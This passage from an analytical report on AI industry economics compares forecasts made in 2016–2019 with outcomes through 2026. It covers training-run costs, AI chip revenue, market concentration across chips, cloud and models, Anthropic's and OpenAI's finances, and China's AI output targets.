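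The regularity of the curve mattered more than its slope, because it let a laboratory train a series of small, cheap models and use their results to estimate the error of a model a thousand times more expensive. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing. By then, Hoffmann's group at DeepMind had corrected earlier guidance on how to divide computing between model size and training text, so the same budget could produce a better model.

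Scaling laws made the results of AI investment more predictable. A company that bought ten times as many chips in 2022 had a good idea of the improvement it would get, whereas a company that hired ten brilliant researchers in 2015 had no idea whether they would discover anything. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it reportedly agreed to invest about $10 billion more. Scaling laws describe an experimental trend that may not hold at larger scales, but so far it has held well enough for companies to keep investing.

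### Price times quantity

Hall and Pesenti were right about the price. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, show that the cost of computation continued to fall rapidly, even allowing for new types of chip and for cloud services, although the decline slowed after the mid-2010s. The mistake was to think that a falling price would make computing power easy to afford. What a developer spends depends on two numbers:

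spending = price of a calculation × number of calculations

If the price per calculation falls by a fraction d each year and the number of calculations is multiplied by g, spending is multiplied by (1 − d) × g. For example, if the price falls by 30 percent a year while developers quadruple the size of their largest runs, spending grows by a factor of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 a year. The table shows this growth for a training run that costs $100,000 at the start.

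| Years later | Price of a calculation (start = 1) | Calculations in the run (start = 1) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 16 | $784,000 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 256 | $6.1 million |
| 6 | 0.12 | 4,096 | $48 million |
| 8 | 0.06 | 65,536 | $378 million |

After eight years, each calculation costs 94 percent less, but training a leading model costs almost 4,000 times as much as the original run. Repeating the original run costs $6,000. The British review considered users who have a fixed task and falling costs, but a company competing to build the best model has to match what its rivals spend.

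By the same arithmetic, the British proposal could have achieved little. If pooling demand had given universities a 30 percent discount, the saving would have covered about four months of growth at this rate.

The real figures look much like the invented ones. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. The next table gives estimates for individual runs from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Stanford AI Index, based on what the chips would have cost to rent.

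| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | Under $1,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | About $4 million |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | About $12 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | About $78 million |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | Meta | 2024 | About $170 million |

Another method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life and gives lower figures, about $40 million for GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's data and the same method, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that by July 2026 the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That growth is a little slower than the earlier trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) predicted runs of more than $1 billion by 2027, and at the recent pace the first would come around the end of that year. Amodei, by then chief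 executive of Anthropic, had expected developers to spend close to that much on a single run in 2024. All of these estimates are uncertain because the leading developers no longer publish details of their models.

Epoch AI estimates that chips and other hardware make up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent.

The final run is also a small part of the computing bill. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and other research. Total bills have grown even faster at some companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion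 in the third quarter of 2026.

### A chip forecast, line by line

Governments rarely put numbers on computing power, but the chip industry's advisers did. McKinsey's *Artificial-intelligence hardware*, published in December 2018, forecast the 2025 market for AI chips in unusual detail. The forecast is a fair test because 2025 has passed and McKinsey was optimistic for the time, telling chip companies that AI was their best opportunity in decades.

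Gartner (2026), a research company, put worldwide chip revenue in 2025 at $793 billion, of which AI chips made up nearly a third, or about $250 billion. The table compares the forecast with the outcome.

| Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips bring in about $67 billion | About $250 billion | Wrong |
| AI chips are almost 20 percent of the market | Nearly a third | Wrong |
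| AI memory brings in $12 billion | High-bandwidth memory alone passed $30 billion | Wrong |
| Sales of ordinary chips grow by about 3.6 percent a year | Just under 4 percent | Right |
| GPUs and custom chips share data-centre training about equally | Nvidia has over 60 percent of all AI computing capacity | Wrong |
| In data centres, CPUs do half of inference and custom chips 40 percent | GPUs do a large share | Wrong |

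McKinsey forecast that sales of AI chips would grow by 18 percent a year, five times as fast as sales of other chips. This implies growth of about 3.6 percent a year for other chips, as shown in the fourth line. Measured from world chip sales of about $420 billion in 2017, other chips did grow at almost exactly that rate. McKinsey's error was almost entirely about AI chips, whose sales grew by about 40 percent a year.

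McKinsey's reasoning about memory shows how the error arose. Memory stores a model's parameters and passes them to the processor. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips with a very fast connection, cost about $25 a gigabyte, compared with $8 for ordinary memory. McKinsey noted that Nvidia and Google were already paying the higher price, but it expected memory to grow more slowly than processors or storage because engineers were finding ways to use fewer bits for each number. Engineers did find ways, but they also went on to build models thousands of times larger. By spring 2026, high-bandwidth memory accounted for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

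The last two lines are harder to score because nobody publishes a clean split between training and inference. The 60 percent figure is from Stanford HAI and covers both. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supplied much of the rest, so McKinsey was right that custom chips would gain ground. McKinsey also forecast that GPUs would have at most a tenth of the inference market. That made sense for small models, which ordinary processors (CPUs) run well enough, but large language models run far too slowly on them. In 2025, Intel, the best-known CPU maker, earned $47.9 billion from all its chips, while AI processors brought in over $200 billion.

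McKinsey's forecast was close through 2022. Growth of 18 percent a year from 2017 gives about $41 billion for 2022, and Gartner's 2023 estimate for that year was about $44 billion. Nearly all of the error came in the three years after the release of ChatGPT. In August 2023, nine months after the release, Gartner forecast that AI chip revenue would reach $119 billion in 2027, a figure the market passed at least two years early.

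Rival forecasts were higher, but some only because they included more products. The research firm IHS Markit forecast a market of nearly $129 billion in 2025, according to Fierce Electronics' *How AI chips will explode 3x by 2025*, about half the actual figure. It counted all the memory and processors in any system that ran AI, so it started from a market of nearly $43 billion in 2018. Its forecast implies growth of about 17 percent a year, slightly less than McKinsey's. Its forecast for processors, $68 billion, was about a third of actual processor revenue.

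Allied Market Research forecast an AI chip market of $91 billion by 2025, growing 45 percent a year from $6.6 billion in 2018. Its growth rate was the closest to what happened, but its 2025 figure was too low because its 2018 figure left out so much. Intel's forecast was the least accurate, although Intel had the most reason to get the number right. In January 2020 it expected a market of $25 billion by 2024, a year in which Nvidia alone sold $77 billion of chips.

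### Capacity and spending in 2026

Analysts now measure the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs, launched in 2022, that would provide the same computing power. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million at the end of 2025, up from 6.9 million a year earlier, with growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The total rose by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only half a million in the fourth, so the year-end figure is probably incomplete. These chips and the equipment around them can draw 29.6 gigawatts, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak.

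On this scale, Japan's ABCI of 2018 was equivalent to about 550 H100s. Britain eventually went well beyond Hall and Pesenti's advice and built a public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol. It cost £225 million, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and has about one three-thousandth of the world's capacity.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. France's five-year AI budget of 2018 would have covered about a twentieth of that.

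In January 2026, Gartner forecast that the world would spend more than $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure that year. By September, it estimated total AI spending at $2.67 trillion, with 56 percent going to infrastructure, according to Heffernan (2026) in *AI Development*. That is about $1.5 trillion for infrastructure, about 50 percent more than the $1 trillion that Amodei and Hernandez gave in 2018 as the world's entire hardware budget.

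Spending may not keep growing at this pace. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Epoch AI separately studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the next obstacle. A serious fall in demand for AI would change that quickly, but others could then buy the data centres cheaply.

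### Cheaper models and better algorithms

Critics of the view that computing power would decide who wins point out that the same AI performance keeps getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the price of electricity, batteries or computing ever fell. A company that waits a year can therefore get the previous year's best performance for less than a tenth of the price. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90 percent of the ability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost.

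The most famous example is DeepSeek, which said that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, had cost about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were thought to spend on comparable models. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as worried investors sold its shares. But the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and it assumed rented chips. Nvidia's chip revenue grew by 64 percent in 2025, according to Gartner, so its customers evidently did not conclude that they needed fewer chips.

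Some evidence that small models can match large ones is weaker than it appears. A Stanford HAI report describes Olmo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as comparable on several tests to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Olmo 3.1 Think has about 32 billion parameters and Grok 4 has about 3 trillion. But on one of those tests, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the report lists a score of 78 percent for the Olmo 3 model and 93 percent for Grok 4, which means the smaller model made about three times as many mistakes. Its score is still impressive for its size, and careful selection of training text explains much of that result.

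The price formula shows why both sides can be right. Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed for a given ability, so a user with a fixed task pays less every year. Frontier developers use the same algorithms in larger training runs and get a better model for the same money or more. Users also ask for more answers when the price falls. If the price fell 13-fold and people asked for 25 times as many answers, total spending would nearly double.

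Finding better algorithms also takes computing power. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, and a laboratory that can test a hundred ideas a week will usually find more improvements than one that can test five. So far, the leading developers have increased their spending on chips as efficiency improved. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, in the same years that Roodman measured the fall in prices. Cheaper models would refute the computing view if these developers cut their spending on chips as efficiency improved.

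The more serious problem for the computing view is that competitors can catch up. If nine-tenths of research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for much less, as Epoch AI points out. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some methods, and developers can train a new model on an older one's answers. Computing power then decides who gets there first, but many others can follow within months. How much the leaders earn depends on how much customers value having a better model for those months. A firm that uses AI to sort invoices will hardly notice the difference, but a software company may pay a great deal for a model that makes fewer mistakes in long programming tasks.

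### When chips were not enough

The companies with the most chips have not always done best. Google had been designing its own AI chips since about 2013, and its researchers invented the transformer, yet OpenAI reached the public first, using rented computers. Meta said in January 2024 that it would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, far more than most of its rivals. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and within months the company was making enormous pay offers to AI researchers. Meta's managers evidently thought they lacked researchers more than chips.

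A laboratory needed large amounts of computing power, but a good small team could do well by convincing a rich partner to supply it. OpenAI and Anthropic own few data centres, and for years Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied most of the computing power the two companies used.

Organisations without access to large amounts of computing power mostly stopped producing notable models. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. OpenAI had warned that some kinds of research were becoming too expensive for universities and asked governments to pay for more computing for academics.

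### Verdict

Hall and Pesenti were right that computing would get cheaper, but most governments wrongly inferred from this that access to computing power would not hold back their researchers and companies. A naive forecast that data and talent would stay the scarce inputs would have been wrong in the same way.

Amodei and Hernandez's forecast that the computing used in the largest training runs might keep doubling every 3.4 months for several more years was wrong, since growth slowed within months. They correctly identified the willingness to pay for more chips as the main cause of growth, which was far more useful to a government than the exact rate. Hwang correctly predicted that most industries would rent AI from a few technology companies and that governments would compete over chips. He expected simulation and self-play to bring this about, but cheap public text mattered more. In both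 cases, computing power replaced the data that other industries owned.

McKinsey's forecast for 2025 was wrong on every line about the size of the AI market, as were all its rivals' forecasts. The modest form of the computing view, that nobody could build a leading model without very large numbers of advanced chips, was right and did better than the other three views. The strong form, that whoever had the most chips would win, was wrong, as Google and Meta found. Japan was right to assume in 2018 that its researchers would need a large public AI computer, but it did not develop a frontier lab.

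## How many firms there are and how large

If a leading model requires enormous numbers of chips, only companies that can pay for them, or find a partner who will, can compete at the top. The plans of 2016–2019 hardly discussed that cost, but they reflected expectations about how many AI companies there would be. Some writers expected many small suppliers, and others expected the existing internet giants to dominate.

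### A crowd of specialists or a few giants

Hall and Pesenti counted more than 200 small British companies developing AI and expected the technology's users to become "much more mixed". A 2018 report for the Greater London Authority was equally optimistic about suppliers, calculating that new ones were forming in London at a rate of 42 percent a year, compared with 24 percent worldwide. Both reports' expectations made sense for the narrow AI of the time, when a company that knew insurance could build an AI system for insurance and no single firm could serve everyone.

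The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that companies and investors put $26–39 billion into AI in 2016, three times as much as in 2013. Technology giants such as Amazon, Baidu and Google spent $20–30 billion of this, roughly three-quarters, mostly on their own research. China's government wanted large AI companies of its own, and its 2017 plan promised "a number of the world's leading AI backbone enterprises" by 2020 (DigiChina's translation). That November the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, and it added the facial-recognition company SenseTime in 2018.

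### Five layers

Neither expectation fits the whole industry, because the number of firms varies greatly between stages of production. The stages include designing chips, making them, renting them out in data centres, training models on them and turning those models into products, such as software for lawyers. Some companies work at several stages. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications.

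| Layer | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost every leading AI chip |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google and Amazon | Nvidia: over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20% and 13% of world spending in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27% and 21% of companies' spending on language models in 2025 |
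| Applications | Thousands of firms | No firm has a large share |

The chip figures come from Stanford HAI and the cloud computing figures from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated the model shares in December 2025. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which it ranked first, and its estimate leaves out consumers, who mostly use ChatGPT.

Only the applications layer looks as Hall and Pesenti expected. Menlo estimated that start-ups took 63 percent of companies' spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The number of AI firms in Britain has risen sharply. IPPR's *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025) draws on a database of 3,256 companies, about sixteen times the 2017 count, although the two counts probably used different definitions.

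British AI revenue is much more concentrated than the number of firms suggests. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimates that AI brought in about £23.9 billion in 2024, up £9.7 billion from 2023. Companies that also have other businesses accounted for 96 percent of the increase, with Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta adding the most. Companies that only do AI earned £4.9 billion in total, less than half of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter.

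### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm and fifty tiny rivals still gets a high score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

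In AI chip design, even without counting Google and Amazon, Nvidia's share contributes at least 60² = 3,600 to the concentration index. That is twice the American threshold and more than a market of three equal firms would score. For models, Menlo's spending shares give 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and the remaining 12 percent of spending could add at most 144.

Measured concentration depends heavily on what counts as the market. In the market for all chips, Nvidia had 15.6 percent of revenue in 2025 and Samsung 9.1 percent, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia becomes first to surpass $100B in annual semiconductor revenue* (2026). The ten largest firms together have a concentration score of about 520, so an official looking only at the whole chip industry would see healthy competition.

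| Market | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing capacity | At least 3,600 | Fewer than 3 |
| Models, by companies' spending | At least 2,770 | Between 3 and 4 |
| Cloud computing, by spending | At least 1,410 | About 7 |
| Notable models, by number released | About 890 | About 11 |
| All chips, by revenue | At least 520 | Fewer than 20 |

The index for notable models is low because it counts releases, and a company can release many models that few people pay for. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 91.6 percent of the notable models of 2025, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Anthropic released only 7 but, on Menlo's figures, earned more from business customers than any of those three. The release count still helps in judging China's choice of champions. Of the five companies the ministry picked, only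 Alibaba was among the leaders in 2025. Baidu had one notable model, and the other three are not among the twenty organisations Stanford HAI lists. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, none of which existed in 2017, had twelve between them.

Cloud computing also looks more concentrated within a single country. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, which puts the concentration index for Britain at 1,800 or more. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched supplier in a year.

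### Why two newcomers reached the top

In 2017, OpenAI was an unlikely pick for industry leader, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Both overtook companies with far more money, partly because those companies had more to lose. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it to the public. Weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers told staff that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also earned more than half of its revenue from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for them.

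The newcomers also committed early and fully to large language models, while the giants spread their researchers over many projects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's focus on selling to companies as a main reason for its lead over OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Businesses pay by usage, so a company whose programmers rely on the model all day brings in far more revenue than a consumer with a monthly subscription.

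Neither company could have paid for its chips alone, so cloud companies covered much of the cost. Microsoft had a competitive reason to help. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned in an internal email that the company was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning, and weeks later Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI. By October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

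Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, and that Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. At an average of at least $11 billion a year, that spending would exceed Amazon's investment in less than two years, though Amazon must pay for the data centres out of this revenue. Amazon also keeps its shares. InterCapital (2026) adds that up to $20 billion of further investment by Amazon depends on milestones, and that the deal covers up to five gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's own chips. Anthropic is therefore a large customer for chips that compete with Nvidia's.

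Google also designs chips that Anthropic uses and sells a rival model, Gemini. Anthropic's filings projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company after its stock-market flotation and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Neither company gets ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that non-voting shares go mainly to "strategic business partners", while a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects most of the board.

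Anthropic depends on the big cloud companies regardless of who controls its votes. Sales through their online marketplaces made up 11 percent of its revenue in 2023, 47 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that the three big cloud companies are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors.

The stakes also weaken the incentive to compete. If Google wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, Google's 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic loses about $13.70 in value, and Google may also lose the money Anthropic would have paid it for chips. Google still gains from winning the customer, but less than a company with no stake would. The Herfindahl index treats every firm as independent, so the figure of 2,770 somewhat understates the concentration of the model layer. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest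 up to $50 billion in OpenAI as well, which gives it shares in the two largest independent labs.

Competition authorities noticed these links but did little about them. In April 2024 the CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and investments connecting Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia with developers of foundation models. It then examined Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for investigation under merger law. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the same three partnerships and reported in January 2025 that they required the labs to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Its staff warned that this could make it harder for the labs to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power. The concern is fair, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed large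 contracts with several suppliers.

### What it costs to stay there

Anthropic's filings give the clearest public accounts of a frontier lab. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic, which did not exist in 2017, had operating costs of $17.5 billion in the third quarter. That is nearly as much as McKinsey's lower estimate for all the technology giants' AI investment in 2016, though Anthropic's costs include serving customers as well as research.

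The net losses are far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but the operating figures are a better guide to the business because most of the net losses are not money spent. Anthropic had raised funds partly by selling convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it owes them, and under accounting rules the company records the increase as a loss. These increases made up $72.4 billion of the first-half loss.

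Anthropic's largest obligations are in the future. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. The plan works only if revenue keeps growing quickly for years.

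Investors have been willing to take the risk. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips, joined the May round. In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

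OpenAI publishes less, but its revenue can be roughly estimated from other figures. According to the Chinese financial journalist 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, the investor Brad Gerstner put the leading labs' combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion in July 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. That would leave roughly $35 billion for OpenAI. The comparison overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through a cloud partner and records the partner's cut as a cost, while OpenAI counts only what remains after the cut. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $80.

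OpenAI has also needed more capital than Anthropic for each dollar of revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated, before the flotation, that Anthropic had 37 cents of annualised revenue for each dollar of capital and OpenAI had 16 cents. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than Anthropic's total a year later.

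### What became of the named start-ups

In its 2018 Sector Deal, the UK government named three British start-ups, Kwiziq, Cleo and Mindtrace, besides DeepMind, SwiftKey and Babylon. BenevolentAI, whose technology arm Pesenti ran while he was writing the 2017 review, is a seventh company.

| Company | Business in 2018 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | General AI research | Part of Google since 2014, now its main AI laboratory |
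| SwiftKey | Predictive phone keyboard | Part of Microsoft since 2016 |
| Babylon | Online medical service | Collapsed in 2023 |
| BenevolentAI | Drug discovery | Listed in Amsterdam in 2022, left the exchange in 2025 after a steep fall in value |
| Cleo | Chatbot for personal finance | Grew large, mostly on American customers |
| Mindtrace | Software for self-driving vehicles | Moved into inspecting factory products |
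| Kwiziq | Language teaching | Still independent and small |

Seven companies are too few for statistics, and the government picked six of them to show Britain at its best. But the only one that trains leading models belongs to a large American company. Cleo, the most successful of those that stayed independent, sells a specialised application, much as Hall and Pesenti would have expected. Pesenti left for Facebook at the start of 2018 to run its AI work.

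### Could models become a commodity?

A commodity is a product, like wheat or copper, that buyers choose by price because they don't care who made it. If AI models were becoming commodities, today's leading firms would soon lose their profits and perhaps their lead, and the concentration of the model layer would matter little.

The case is stronger in late 2026 than it was a year before. 赵 cites an index showing that the price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen to a record low, and says that steep discounts were on offer from Meta, Google and Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Data from Ramp, a business payments company, showed AI use still growing fast while spending was flat at best. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), which uses Ramp's data on more than 85,000 American businesses, finds that spending by the heaviest spenders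 peaked in July. Unrestricted open-weight models were already the second most common kind of notable model in 2025, after models that developers sell through a programming interface.

A cheap model can win a large share of use but only a small share of spending. If open-weight models handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they would receive about 9 percent of spending. Menlo estimated that open-weight models' share of corporate use fell from 19 to 11 percent in 2025. If Ramp's newer payment data are right, the decline has since reversed, but Ramp's customers tend to be smaller than the firms that sign large contracts with cloud companies.

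Anthropic's accounts do not yet look like those of a commodity producer. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though lower prices from new model versions and discounts reduced it by about $600 million, or about a tenth of the increase it would otherwise have had. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, which the company blamed largely on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The pressure on its profits came more from scarce computing power than from rival models.

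Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) why a market like this may tend towards a few firms. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the cost of each answer falls as sales rise:

average cost = F / q + c

Here F is the cost of developing the model, q the quantity sold and c the cost of producing one more unit. If F is $1 billion and c is $1 per million tokens, a company that sells a billion batches of a million tokens has an average cost of $2 a batch. A rival with a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11. Korinek and Vipra described competition among the leading developers as fierce but warned that one or a few of them could come to dominate the market. They also worried about vertical integration, in which a company that owns the chips or the cloud also sells its own model and can favour it over others.

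The number of firms often stays small even when a market grows rapidly. A larger market lets more firms recover the fixed cost F, but it can also raise that cost. John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where firms can attract customers by spending more on quality, they spend more as the market grows, and few firms can keep up. Model developers have behaved this way, increasing their training budgets as the market has grown.

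A few firms hold most of the market, but it has not tipped to one of them so far because models become outdated within months. The leader has to pay F again for each new generation, and a competitor can overtake it each time. According to Menlo, OpenAI's share of corporate spending fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent.

Companies can build large businesses on other firms' models. Investors valued Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, at $29.3 billion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion. Anysphere can switch between model suppliers, which supports the view that models are a commodity. But it also competes with those suppliers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell programming tools. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its models for Windsurf, a rival of Cursor,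 after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf complained that it had very little notice and had to find capacity elsewhere, which would have been easier if models were a commodity like wheat.

### Verdict

The expectation of many start-ups and specialist suppliers was right for applications, where thousands of firms compete and newcomers have done well, but wrong for chips, cloud computing and models. Hall and Pesenti's forecast that AI's users would become much more varied was also right, since businesses of every kind now rent the same models.

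The expectation that the existing internet giants would dominate was more accurate, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google control cloud computing and own large stakes in the AI labs. But it missed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia would lead in models and chips. A naive forecast from 2018 would have made the same mistakes. China assumed that its government could pick the country's leading companies in advance, but of those it picked, only Alibaba became a leader.

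The House of Lords committee correctly warned that large American companies would dominate AI, but it attributed their dominance to data. The industry became concentrated because computing was expensive and these companies could pay for it. McKinsey was closer to the cause when it pointed to their cash. A government that followed the committee's reasoning would have inspected data sets while the contracts that tied the labs to their cloud suppliers went through without a merger investigation.

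## Which countries lead

The leading companies in cloud computing, chip design and models are nearly all American, and China is the only other country with several developers close behind them. The ranking looked much the same in 2018, but many people expected it to change. China's State Council wanted the country to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee thought China could pass the United States in applying AI to business in as few as two years, and South Korea's government planned to catch up with both countries by 2022.

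### China's output targets

Chinese planners set numerical targets for the AI industry, which few other governments did. According to DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, they wanted the core AI industry, the category Chinese statistics use for the output of AI firms, to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Related industries were to reach 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan in the same years. The planners expected China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to lead them in some technologies by 2025.

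China's industry ministry estimated output in 2017 at only 18 billion yuan, according to FactorDaily's *Breaking down China's AI ambitions*. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) calculated from a similar estimate that output would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet the 2020 target.

China's AI industry grew quickly, but not fast enough to stay on course for its 2020 target. The Internet Society of China put the industry at 33.9 billion yuan in 2018 and forecast 71 billion for 2020, according to *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) quotes a vice minister who gave the 51 billion figure in September 2020. To meet the target, the industry would have had to triple in a single year.

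Four months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, put the industry's 2020 output at 303.1 billion yuan, twice the target (Xinhua, 2021). CAICT also gave a growth rate of 15.1 percent, which implies output of about 263 billion yuan in 2019, five times the vice minister's figure.

| Year | Target, billion yuan | Early, narrow counts | CAICT's broader count |
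|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 18 | – |
| 2018 | – | 34 | – |
| 2019 | – | 51 | About 263 |
| 2020 | 150 | 71 (forecast) | 303 |
| 2024 | – | – | Over 900 |
| 2025 | 400 | – | Over 1,200 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | – | – |

In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, confirmed that China's core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). CAICT put growth that year at 40 percent (Xinhua, *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct*, 2026). By these figures, China reached its 2030 target five years early.

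The totals for the years in between are inconsistent. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) takes its figure from a report published at a trade fair, while CAICT's figures for 2024 imply about 730 billion yuan for 2023. China's internet statistics centre put 2024 at just over 700 billion, according to *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025). A 2023 Global Times article cites a forecast of just over 600 billion for 2026, half of what the government now reports for 2025. The boom after ChatGPT explains part of that difference, but different definitions probably explain some of it too.

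### What counts as core AI

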